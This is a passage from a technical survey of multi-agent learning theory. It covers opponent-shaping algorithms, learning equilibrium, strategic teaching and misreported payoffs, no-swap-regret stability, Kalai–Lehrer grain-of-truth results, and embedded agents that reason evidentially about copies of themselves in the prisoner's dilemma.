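In November 2026, Lee and colleagues ran tournaments between several of these methods and one of their own, called DUOS. DUOS learns an update rule, whereas earlier steering agents learned policies or followed hand-derived rules. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes the agent's own record of play as input and outputs changes to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The network requires the agent's own payoffs and the actions the agent observed, but not the opponent's payoffs, parameters or learning rule.

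The researchers trained the network to maximise reward over 100 matches, starting each time from a random policy. Its opponents were copies of itself, naive learners, and players that almost always chose the same action. The researchers then trained new opponents to exploit the rule the network had learned, added them to the pool of opponents, and repeated the process six times.

The table shows some of the results for a prisoner's dilemma in which the reward is 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each entry is the row method's average reward against the column method over 50 matches. This version of LOLA estimates the opponent's policy from its actions.

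| | Naive learner | LOLA | M-FOS | SHAPER | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | – | 2.60 | 1.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | – | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.76 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.66 | – | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.92 | 1.35 | – | 2.13 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 2.58 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.93 |

M-FOS and SHAPER did very well against naive learners but earned less than half the cooperative payoff against each other. In chicken, where a crash scores 0, they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 against each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

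DUOS was more flexible. By the end of its matches with a naive learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Against copies of itself, DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match with the naive learner, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy. DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

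These results did not extend to every game. In Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, the learned rule was almost the same as an ordinary policy-gradient update, and DUOS finished third of five.

The trained exploiters come closest to a test of equilibrium, because they search for profitable deviations. Training DUOS against them in matching pennies reduced what an exploiter could win from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. Unlike ordinary opponents, the exploiter had access to DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. Even so, a player could avoid any average loss by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, which is the equilibrium strategy and requires no learning.

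## When agents choose how they learn

Suppose each player in Bach or Stravinsky chooses one of two update rules. A player who holds out goes to their favourite concert every round, and a player who adapts learns to go wherever the other goes. The table gives the long-run average rewards, assuming that two players who adapt end up alternating between the concerts.

| | Column holds out | Column adapts |
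|---|---|---|
| Row holds out | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row adapts | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

As in the earlier example with the counting rule, neither player gains by deviating if the row player holds out and the column player adapts. The same is true if the roles are reversed. If both hold out, they earn 0 forever. Either could then earn 1 by adapting, but each would prefer that the other adapt.

The choice of rules is therefore a game of chicken, and the definition of active equilibrium does not determine which player adapts. If the players can also pick their rules at random before play begins, there is a third equilibrium, in which each holds out with probability 1/3. Each then has an expected payoff of 4/3 per round, but with probability 1/9 both hold out and earn nothing.

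Two steering agents could reach the same deadlock without committing to it. If both maximise their long-run average reward, the time already lost gives neither a reason to stop.

### Learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz argued in 2004 that agents built by different designers have no reason to use the same learning algorithm. Each designer's choice of algorithm is then a move in a game against the other designers. In their model, two players repeatedly play a game whose payoff table $M$ neither knows at the start. Their algorithms $\pi$ and $\rho$ turn the history of play into action probabilities, and $U_i(M,\pi,\rho)$ is the lower limit of player $i$'s expected average reward. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, for every table $M$ in a given class and all alternatives $\pi'$ and $\rho'$,

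$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho)\le U_1(M,\pi,\rho),\qquad U_2(M,\pi,\rho')\le U_2(M,\pi,\rho).$$

An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly. Within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions and the desired precision, each player's average reward must be nearly as high as in some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Within a polynomial number of rounds, deviating must stop yielding more than a small gain, except with a small probability.

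Such an equilibrium exists if both players can see each other's actions and payoffs. The proof constructs one:

1. With $k$ actions each, the players spend $k^2$ rounds trying every joint action once.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they have discovered, using a shared rule to pick one if there are several, and play it from then on.
3. If one player departs from this plan, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff. The punisher assumes that every untried joint action gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, plays the most harmful mixed strategy under that assumption, and corrects the table whenever a new joint action occurs.

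The punishment works in an unknown game because the punisher is optimistic. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose both players choose Bach in the first round, and the column player deviates by repeating Bach in the second. The row player has seen only one cell of the table, so it optimistically assumes that the column player earns 0 in the other three and always chooses Stravinsky. The column player can either keep choosing Bach and earn 0, or choose Stravinsky and earn 2, which reveals the missing payoff. The row player then chooses Bach with probability 2/3, which holds the column player to 2/3 per round. In general, the deviator either earns no more than its minmax value on average or reveals a new cell, which can happen at most $k^2$ times.

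Here the shared selection rule determines who adapts, and it produces a learning equilibrium whether it picks Bach or Stravinsky. The construction is efficient in the number of rounds but not necessarily in computation, because step 2 requires finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is PPAD-hard.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also consider players who can pay each other to maximise their total reward. If both players go to Bach, the formula has the row player pay the column player 5/6 per round, which leaves the row player with 7/6 and the column player with 11/6. Both amounts are well above the 2/3 a deviator would get. This version extends to Markov games if the players see everything and know how long the best joint policy takes to approach its long-run average.

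An equilibrium may not exist if players cannot see each other's payoffs. Player 1 has the same payoffs in the following two games and so cannot tell them apart.

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

Game 1 has only one Nash equilibrium, (Down, Right), and game 2 has only (Up, Left). An efficient learning equilibrium would have to lead to the Nash equilibrium of whichever game is being played. But in game 2, player 2 can act as if the game were game 1. Play then goes to (Down, Right), which raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts player 1's from 6 to 1.

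If the players always receive identical payoffs, each needs to see only their own payoff. They can play at random until they have probably tried every joint action, and then each can repeat the action they played when the highest payoff first appeared.

The table compares learning equilibrium with active equilibrium.

| | Learning equilibrium | Active equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent chooses | An algorithm that may use the whole history | A starting policy and an available update rule |
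| The condition must hold | In every game of a class, with the same algorithms | In one game, from every starting state |
| Knowledge of payoffs at the start | None | Not specified |
| Objective | Lower limit of the average reward | Limit of the average reward |
| Speed and payoff guarantees | Both, in the efficient version | Neither |
| Existence | Proved for two-player repeated games with visible payoffs | Not guaranteed |

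The lower limit of the running average has a value even when the average never settles, as in fictitious play on Shapley's pattern. The objective of active equilibrium is undefined in that case. Requiring the same algorithms to work in every game is also demanding. A row player who always chooses Bach is in active equilibrium with a column player who gives way after three rounds. But if the row player received 5 for meeting at Stravinsky, always choosing Bach would be a mistake, so this pair of algorithms is not a learning equilibrium for a class that includes both games.

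In 2006, Shoham and colleagues knew of no other work that asked which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, and noted that some game theorists explicitly rejected the idea. One practical weakness of the 2004 construction is that a single mistake can trigger permanent punishment. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) presents a family of algorithms that remain in equilibrium even if agents fail to follow them for a finite time.

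### Schipper's theorem on strategic teaching

Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, showed that the incentive to pretend is much more general. He considered learning rules that are uncoupled, meaning they ignore the other player's payoffs, and that lead to a pure Nash equilibrium in every finite game that has one. To determine whether players would want to adopt such rules, he scored each pair of rules by the players' long-run average rewards, averaged over all two-player games of a given size. He proved that no pair with both properties is a Nash equilibrium under this scoring.

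The proof uses two games that differ only in what the row player earns from Bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top, in both games | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Bottom, in the first game | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |
| Bottom, in the second game | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

In the first game, Bottom is always better for the row player, and the only equilibrium is (Bottom, Left). In the second, Top is always better, and the only equilibrium is (Top, Right), which gives the row player 13. Suppose the players are in the second game, but the row player acts as their learning rule would in the first. The column player has the same payoffs and observes the same things as in the first game, so their rule leads to Left, and the row player earns 15 instead of 13.

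One example is Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule, under which a player repeats an action if neither player changed actions between the last two rounds and the action is a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. If the row player always chooses Bottom, the column player settles on Left after choosing it twice in a row by chance, which takes six rounds on average.

The incentive to deceive remains after averaging over games, because the same deception works after any sufficiently small change to the payoffs. It is therefore profitable in a positive share of games, and the row player can follow the original rule in all the others. Schipper also showed that a teacher can pretend in every game to have payoffs that make the Stackelberg action dominant. This earns the teacher at least the Stackelberg value for single actions, averaged over all games with a pure equilibrium.

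Multiplicative weights does not reach Nash equilibrium in every game, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But any two no-regret learners would end up at (Top, Right) in the second game, and either kind of column player would respond with Left if the row player always chose Bottom. Two no-regret learners are therefore not in active equilibrium in that game if the row player could instead choose Bottom in every round.

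The teacher in this argument knows the column player's payoffs, but does not need to if the column player's rule is uncoupled, does not depend on the date and uses only a limited number of past rounds. The teacher can first act out each possible pattern of preferences for a long time, observe the responses, and then imitate the most profitable pattern. This requires a longer memory than the column player's.

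Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm avoids the problem by using both players' payoffs. Schipper found uncoupled solutions only for classes of games he called "strategically trivial", in which each player can work out an equilibrium action from their own payoffs. These include games that players can solve by discarding weakly dominated actions once, and games with one outcome that both players prefer to all others.

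*Convergence*, by Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, reports laboratory experiments in which some participants acted as teachers: they tried to influence their opponents' beliefs and lead play to a more favourable outcome. The presence of these teachers appeared to help play reach a Nash equilibrium rather than prevent it.

### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

A person can deceive others this way by giving false information to their own software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter their payoffs into a no-regret learning agent that plays for them. The users cannot change the learning algorithm, but false payoffs change how it responds to experience, so reporting them is a limited way of choosing an update rule.

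The following table reproduces the numbers in their first example. Only the users know their own payoffs in the top-left cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

If both users are truthful, the row agent learns to play Bottom, the column agent responds with Left, and each user earns 2. If the row user reports 5 instead of 1, the reported game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which the row agent plays Top with probability 1/2 and the column agent plays Left with probability 1/4. The row user's true payoff then averages 3. Larger lies make Left rarer and bring this average closer to 3.5.

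The column user can also lie by reporting just under 4 instead of 3. The row agent then plays Top almost always. If both users exaggerate, play approaches (Top, Right), where they earn 3 and 4. Both earn more than if both were honest, although the row user would prefer to be the only one lying.

In the second example, two competing firms both lie, and both end up worse off. Each firm chooses how much to produce at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity.

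| Costs the firms report | Quantities | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that reports a lower cost makes its own agent produce more, and the other agent learns to produce less. But when both firms choose their reports strategically, each produces 2/5 and earns 28% less than if both had reported honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

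They also proved that a user with a dominant action has an incentive to lie whenever the game's Stackelberg outcome differs from its truthful equilibrium, if the user can report a wide enough range of payoffs. In a companion paper on auctions, they found that users should report truthfully to their agents in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions, which is the reverse of the usual advice for auctions without learning agents.

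### When no-swap-regret learning is stable

Low swap regret limits what an opponent can gain by steering a learning algorithm, but it does not make that algorithm a best response to the opponent's. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* considers two players who simultaneously commit to learning algorithms. The best reply to a no-swap-regret learner earns the Stackelberg value, while two such learners approach a correlated equilibrium. Therefore, except in games with certain ties, some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is in approximate equilibrium if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values. Every such pair is in approximate equilibrium if and only if every correlated equilibrium does. Linear programming can check both conditions.

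| Game | Stackelberg values | Are no-swap-regret algorithms in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2, −2 | Every pair |
| DVORAK or QWERTY | 5, 5 | Only pairs that reach DVORAK |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2, 2 | No pair |

In Bach or Stravinsky, both players would need to average 2, but their payoffs never add up to more than 3, so at least one of them would do better by holding out for the outcome it prefers. The paper also proves that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, no pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception, because their Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff.

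Sometimes a player gains by adopting a weaker standard of learning. The paper gives this example:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players have no swap regret, the row player averages 0. If they instead repeat the six-round schedule AZ, AZ, CZ, BY, BY, CY, the row player averages 1, and no single action would have earned it more against the same column choices. The column player still has no swap regret, because it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The row player has swap regret, because C would have earned more than B against Y, but playing C in those rounds would give the column player a reason to stop playing Y.

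Two algorithms can be designed to follow this schedule while each keeps its regret guarantees against any opponent. Each switches to an ordinary learning rule if the other departs from the schedule too often. In this game, a row player facing a no-swap-regret learner never loses in the long run by switching from a no-swap-regret algorithm to an ordinary no-regret one, and may gain.

### Choosing without knowing the opponent's goals

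The best algorithm usually depends on the opponent's payoffs, which a learner may not know. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, asked which algorithms a learner could sensibly commit to in that position. The optimizer sees the algorithm and plays the sequence that is best for itself. Let $V_L(\mathcal A,u_O)$ be the learner's resulting average payoff when it uses algorithm $\mathcal A$ and the optimizer has payoffs $u_O$. Algorithm $\mathcal A'$ Pareto-dominates $\mathcal A$ if

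$$V_L(\mathcal A',u_O)\ge V_L(\mathcal A,u_O)\quad\text{for every }u_O,$$

with strict inequality for a set of optimizer payoffs of positive measure. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

This does not rank all algorithms. If the row player in Bach or Stravinsky commits to a no-swap-regret algorithm, a column player with the usual payoffs always chooses Stravinsky, and the row player earns 1. The row player would earn 2 by committing to Bach. But if the column player prefers going to Stravinsky alone over going to Bach together, the no-swap-regret algorithm still earns the row player 1, while committing to Bach earns 0.

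Arunachaleswaran and colleagues represent each learning algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of joint actions that an optimizer can produce against it. The optimizer picks its favourite point on the menu. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, which consists of the outcomes where the learner best-responds to a fixed mixed strategy of the optimizer, and averages of these outcomes. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains all of these points and may contain more.

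Whether the additional outcomes hurt the learner depends on how much it earns from them. If a no-regret menu has finitely many corners, the algorithm is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu. In the lag game, the optimizer led a mean-based learner to an outcome where the learner averaged 0, the least any no-regret learner can average in that game. A no-swap-regret learner would not have allowed this outcome. Allowing it adds a new worst case to the menu, and some optimizers will choose it.

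No-swap-regret algorithms are therefore Pareto-optimal. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found large classes of games in which another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights and the rest of the follow-the-regularised-leader family. The dominating algorithm is often not itself no-swap-regret. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, because a learner can add outcomes to the no-swap-regret menu as long as they are better for the learner than the worst case. A learner with a guess about the optimizer's payoffs could add an outcome that both would like and keep its no-regret guarantee in case the guess is wrong.

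The analysis assumes that the optimizer finds its best response, but Assos et al. and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that finding one against multiplicative weights is NP-hard in general. Real opponents may therefore choose other outcomes from the menu, which could leave the learner better or worse off.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends the result to polytope games, in which a strategy is a point in a shape with flat sides instead of a distribution over a list of actions. An algorithm is again Pareto-optimal if its profile swap regret, the paper's version of swap regret, always grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For any algorithm whose profile swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, there is an optimizer against which the learner would earn strictly more per round by using an algorithm whose regret cannot grow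 that fast.

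## Learners that predict each other and themselves

A learner is easiest to steer for a player who knows the learner's update rule. A Bayesian player without that knowledge can forecast the learner's behaviour instead. It lists strategies that the other player might be using, gives each a prior probability, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. It plays a best response to its current forecast. The list can include learning rules, so an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing can still be predictable.

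### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which such players discount future rewards, know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' forecasts become accurate, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses.

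Suppose the column player in Bach or Stravinsky alternates between the concerts. The row player starts by giving alternation a 1% probability and otherwise expects coin tosses. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds of alternation, so its probability is 91% after 10 rounds and 99.99% after 20. Starting from one in a million, it would reach 99.9% after 30 rounds. If the true strategy has prior probability $w$, the expected forecasting error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all rounds, is at most $\ln(1/w)$. This bound is 4.6 for a prior of 1% and 13.8 for one in a million. Bayes' rule similarly limited the number of surprised opponents in the reputation model.

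Once the forecasts are nearly right, each player best-responds to something close to what the other does. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to dynamics without memory, and these players use the whole history.

### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

Players can correctly predict what will happen and still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose two players cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, each believing that the other would punish a single defection by defecting forever. Both would actually keep cooperating whatever happened. If the discount factor is at least 1/2, cooperating is a best response to the mistaken belief, so neither player ever defects and discovers the mistake.

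Kalai and Lehrer called this a subjective Nash equilibrium. Each player best-responds to their own beliefs, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that occurs in play. The two cooperators are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either could gain by defecting. But two players who really would carry out the threat are in one, and their play is the same. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in repeated games where everyone sees all actions and knows their own payoffs, every subjective equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

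The equivalence fails when agents must also learn their payoffs. An agent might expect disaster if it departs from its current policy, so it never departs and never learns whether it was right. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, prove that in this more general setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Subjective equilibrium therefore rules out almost nothing unless something restricts the beliefs or makes the agents explore.

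### Why the condition is hard to meet

The grain of truth is a stronger requirement than it sounds, because each player's list has to contain a strategy that is a best response to the other player's list. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that reasonable lists tend to fail this test. Matching pennies shows the problem in a simplified form.

Suppose each player believes the other is using a strategy from the same list of deterministic strategies, and gives every strategy on it positive probability. Suppose also that for every strategy on the list, the list contains the strategy that always shows the opposite side. Let $\pi$ be the row player's best response to these beliefs. If $\pi$ were on the list, its opposite would be too, and a column player who used that opposite would win every round. But the row player gave the opposite strategy positive probability, so they would learn to predict it and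 start winning. This is a contradiction, so $\pi$ cannot be on the list, and the column player gives the row player's actual strategy zero probability.

Adding $\pi$ to the column player's list does not solve the problem, because it changes the column player's beliefs and hence their best response, which may now be missing from the row player's list. The lists have to form a fixed point, in which each player's list already contains the other player's best response.

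Dean Foster and Peyton Young strengthened the objection in 2001. They found very simple games in which players who are unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs can vary continuously, and no prior can give positive probability to every possibility in a continuum.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

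*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a list that does contain its own best responses. An ideal Bayesian agent that considers every program is not itself a program, so the paper replaces ordinary programs with imaginary machines connected to an oracle, a device that returns answers no program could compute. The oracle is reflective, meaning that it answers questions about machines connected to that same oracle, such as whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2.

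Self-reference could make such an oracle inconsistent. Suppose a machine queries the oracle with this question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Both answers are then wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent. Randomization similarly gives matching pennies an equilibrium.

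The environments that these machines can produce include ones containing Bayesian agents that consider all such environments. This gives the agents a grain of truth, but they may still do badly in an unknown environment if they never test a mistaken belief. The 2016 paper therefore also considers Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while, and then draws again. Agents that explore this way converge to an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium for every $\epsilon>0$.

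*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to every computable game, even when the players do not know which game they are playing. Its strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probabilities, though in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Even a complete solution does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium.

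### Why an agent would predict itself

To predict you, I have to consider what you predict about me, which depends on what I predict about you, and so on. Learning-aware algorithms such as LOLA usually stop this regress by assuming that the other agent is a simpler learner. Meulemans and colleagues instead look for forecasts that are consistent with one another, and have each agent forecast its own actions as well.

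They give two reasons. First, other agents hold beliefs about the agent and act on them, so a full description of its world has to include the agent itself. Second, the agent's behaviour can be evidence of how others behave. For example, two copies of one AI model are likely to act alike, as are two programs that independently found the same solution to a task.

The agent therefore has a prior over universes. A universe $\lambda$ specifies the probabilities of the agent's own actions and of everything it observes. After history $h$, if the agent takes action $a$, it updates its beliefs and forecasts its next observation $e$ by

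$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda'\mid h)\,\lambda'(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

The first formula treats the agent's own action as evidence about the other player, whereas an ordinary Bayesian player learns about others only from their actions. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that both players will cooperate and a 50% chance that both will defect. Before acting, it gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. If it conditions on cooperating itself, that chance becomes 100%.

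An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward under these forecasts. If the agent's beliefs about itself and about others are independent, its actions carry no information about the others, and it behaves exactly like one of Kalai and Lehrer's players.

### Embedded equilibria

In a repeated game, policies $\pi_i$ and forecasting models $\rho_i$ form an $\epsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium if, for every agent $i$:

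1. $\pi_i$ is an embedded best response to $\rho_i$.
2. The probabilities that $\rho_i$ gives to any future event differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon$.

The exact version, with $\epsilon = 0$, needs an extra rule for actions the agent is certain not to take, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit. Suppose an agent's model gives probability $1-\delta$ to mutual cooperation and $\delta$ to mutual defection. However small $\delta$ is, the model predicts that the other player will certainly defect if the agent does. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the agent becomes sure that both will cooperate, but still expects −2 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even when the game is played only once.

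An embedded equilibrium replaces private beliefs with shared knowledge of the policies actually in use and of a distribution $q$ that describes how the agents' behaviour is related. An agent's forecasts follow from the actual policies for actions it might take, and from $q$ for all other actions. Each policy must be a best response to the resulting forecasts.

If $q$ treats the others' policies as fixed, the condition for an embedded equilibrium is the ordinary Nash condition, so every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some $q$. Mutual cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium if $q$ gives a player who defects at least a 50% chance of meeting defection. The choice of $q$ has to come from facts about the agents, such as a shared origin, because the payoff table does not determine it. Analysts who disagree about those facts can therefore disagree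 about which outcomes are equilibria.

Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium produces. Kalai and Lehrer's equivalence between subjective and ordinary equilibrium therefore does not extend to embedded equilibria.

### The convergence theorem

Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every $\epsilon>0$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\epsilon$, the agents' policies and models form an $\epsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem has four conditions:

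- The game is infinitely repeated, and the agents see all actions and know their own payoffs.
- Every agent plays an embedded best response.
- Every agent's model gives positive probability to every finite history, so its forecasts are defined whatever it does.
- Every agent's model has a grain of truth about the actual universe, which includes the agent's own policy.

If all agents also have the same model, play comes close to that of an $\epsilon$-embedded equilibrium.

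The proof applies a classical theorem on Bayesian forecasts, so most of the difficulty is in satisfying the last condition. This is harder than in ordinary learning, where the truth does not depend on the learner's prior. Here, changing the prior can change the agent's policy, which is part of the truth the prior has to cover.

### Two copies in the prisoner's dilemma

In the clearest example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to cooperate for the sake of later rewards. The agents do not know that they are identical. Each assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution of deterministic policies.

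Because the agents are in fact identical and deterministic, they always make the same move. Let $m$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the distribution would have made the moves seen so far. Two copies would both make these moves with probability $m$, and two independent policies with probability $m^2$. The probability that the other agent is a copy is therefore

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}.$$

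If the other agent is a copy, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns −2, so cooperating is better by 1; otherwise it is worse by 1. If the other agent is a copy with probability $p$, the expected advantage of cooperating is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so the agent cooperates once $p$ exceeds 1/2.

For example, let $\alpha=0.1$ and suppose 5% of policies never cooperate after mutual defection. Of the other 95%, half cooperate in the first round, a quarter wait until the second, an eighth until the third, and so on. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, $m=0.05+0.95/2^k$.

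| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 17% | Defect |
| 3 | 28% | Defect |
| 4 | 40% | Defect |
| 5 | 50.4% | Cooperate |
| 6 | 79% | Cooperate |

They also cooperate in every later round, but this depends on the prior. If $\alpha$ were below about 4.8%, $p$ would never reach 1/2 and they would defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

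Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a large $\alpha$, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many words as describing two different ones. They also prove that a standard prior favouring simple universes always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, but the link may be too weak for cooperation in a particular game.

The cooperation is also fragile. The copy hypothesis in this example allows no mismatches, so if one agent accidentally defected while the other cooperated, $p$ would fall to zero and both would defect from then on.

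### Two different reasons to cooperate

In an active equilibrium, a player's reason to cooperate is causal. Each of two tit-for-tat players cooperates because defecting now would make the other defect later. This reason disappears in a single round with simultaneous moves, where nothing a player does can change what the other does. The two copies instead cooperate because each one's choice is evidence of what the other is choosing at the same moment, even though it does not affect that choice.

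A patient agent has a causal reason to cooperate with an unrelated tit-for-tat player, but no evidential one. In a single round against a copy of itself, it has only an evidential reason. A correlated equilibrium does not provide an evidential reason, because a player who ignores its signal still expects the others to follow theirs.

Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it excludes the evidential reason for cooperating. The agent's move has no causal effect on the copy's, so the agent should assign the same probability to the copy cooperating whichever action it considers. Whatever that probability is, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. On this view, the agent's cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates but does not cause it to.

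Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is trying to predict. If it treats its choice as an outside intervention, it discards evidence about similar agents, and two copies that do so earn −2 each instead of −1. They add that models trained to predict sequences of actions and observations naturally estimate conditional probabilities, and are harder to use for causal interventions.

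The payoff comparison is correct but does not settle the dispute. A causal decision theorist can accept that pairs of evidential reasoners do better and still point out that each would have earned 0 by defecting while the other cooperated. The two sides disagree about what would happen if an agent took an action it never takes, and the agents' actual play provides no evidence on that.

An agent's behaviour may not show which kind of reasoning it uses, either. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It makes the same choices as the agent in the table, but cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other agent to cooperate. This belief is false, but two such agents playing each other never observe anything that contradicts it.

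### The universal version cannot be computed

The example uses a short list of policies chosen to suit the game. For a general theory, Meulemans and colleagues give the agent a prior over all computable universes, as well as universes that contain agents like itself. They do this in two ways: by adapting reflective oracles, and by using a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' own forecasting model, which they call a reflective universal inductor. They prove that such an inductor exists, but agents that use it can only plan approximately, over a finite number of steps, and must all share one prior. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning.

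Neither kind of agent is computable. A neural network could only approximate one, and it would probably lack an exact grain of truth. Nobody has established how much of the theory holds for such approximations. Even with a grain of truth, some agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and rely on forecasts of their own behaviour after that, never converge to a best response.

Convergence is also weaker outside repeated games. When agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their payoffs, they approach a correlated version of subjective embedded equilibrium. Untested beliefs about disaster can again support almost any behaviour.

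The forecasts' consistency also depends on all agents consulting the same oracle, whose answers already take everyone's reasoning into account. Two pricing programs from different companies would have no shared oracle. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how separately built agents could reach even approximately consistent forecasts without one.
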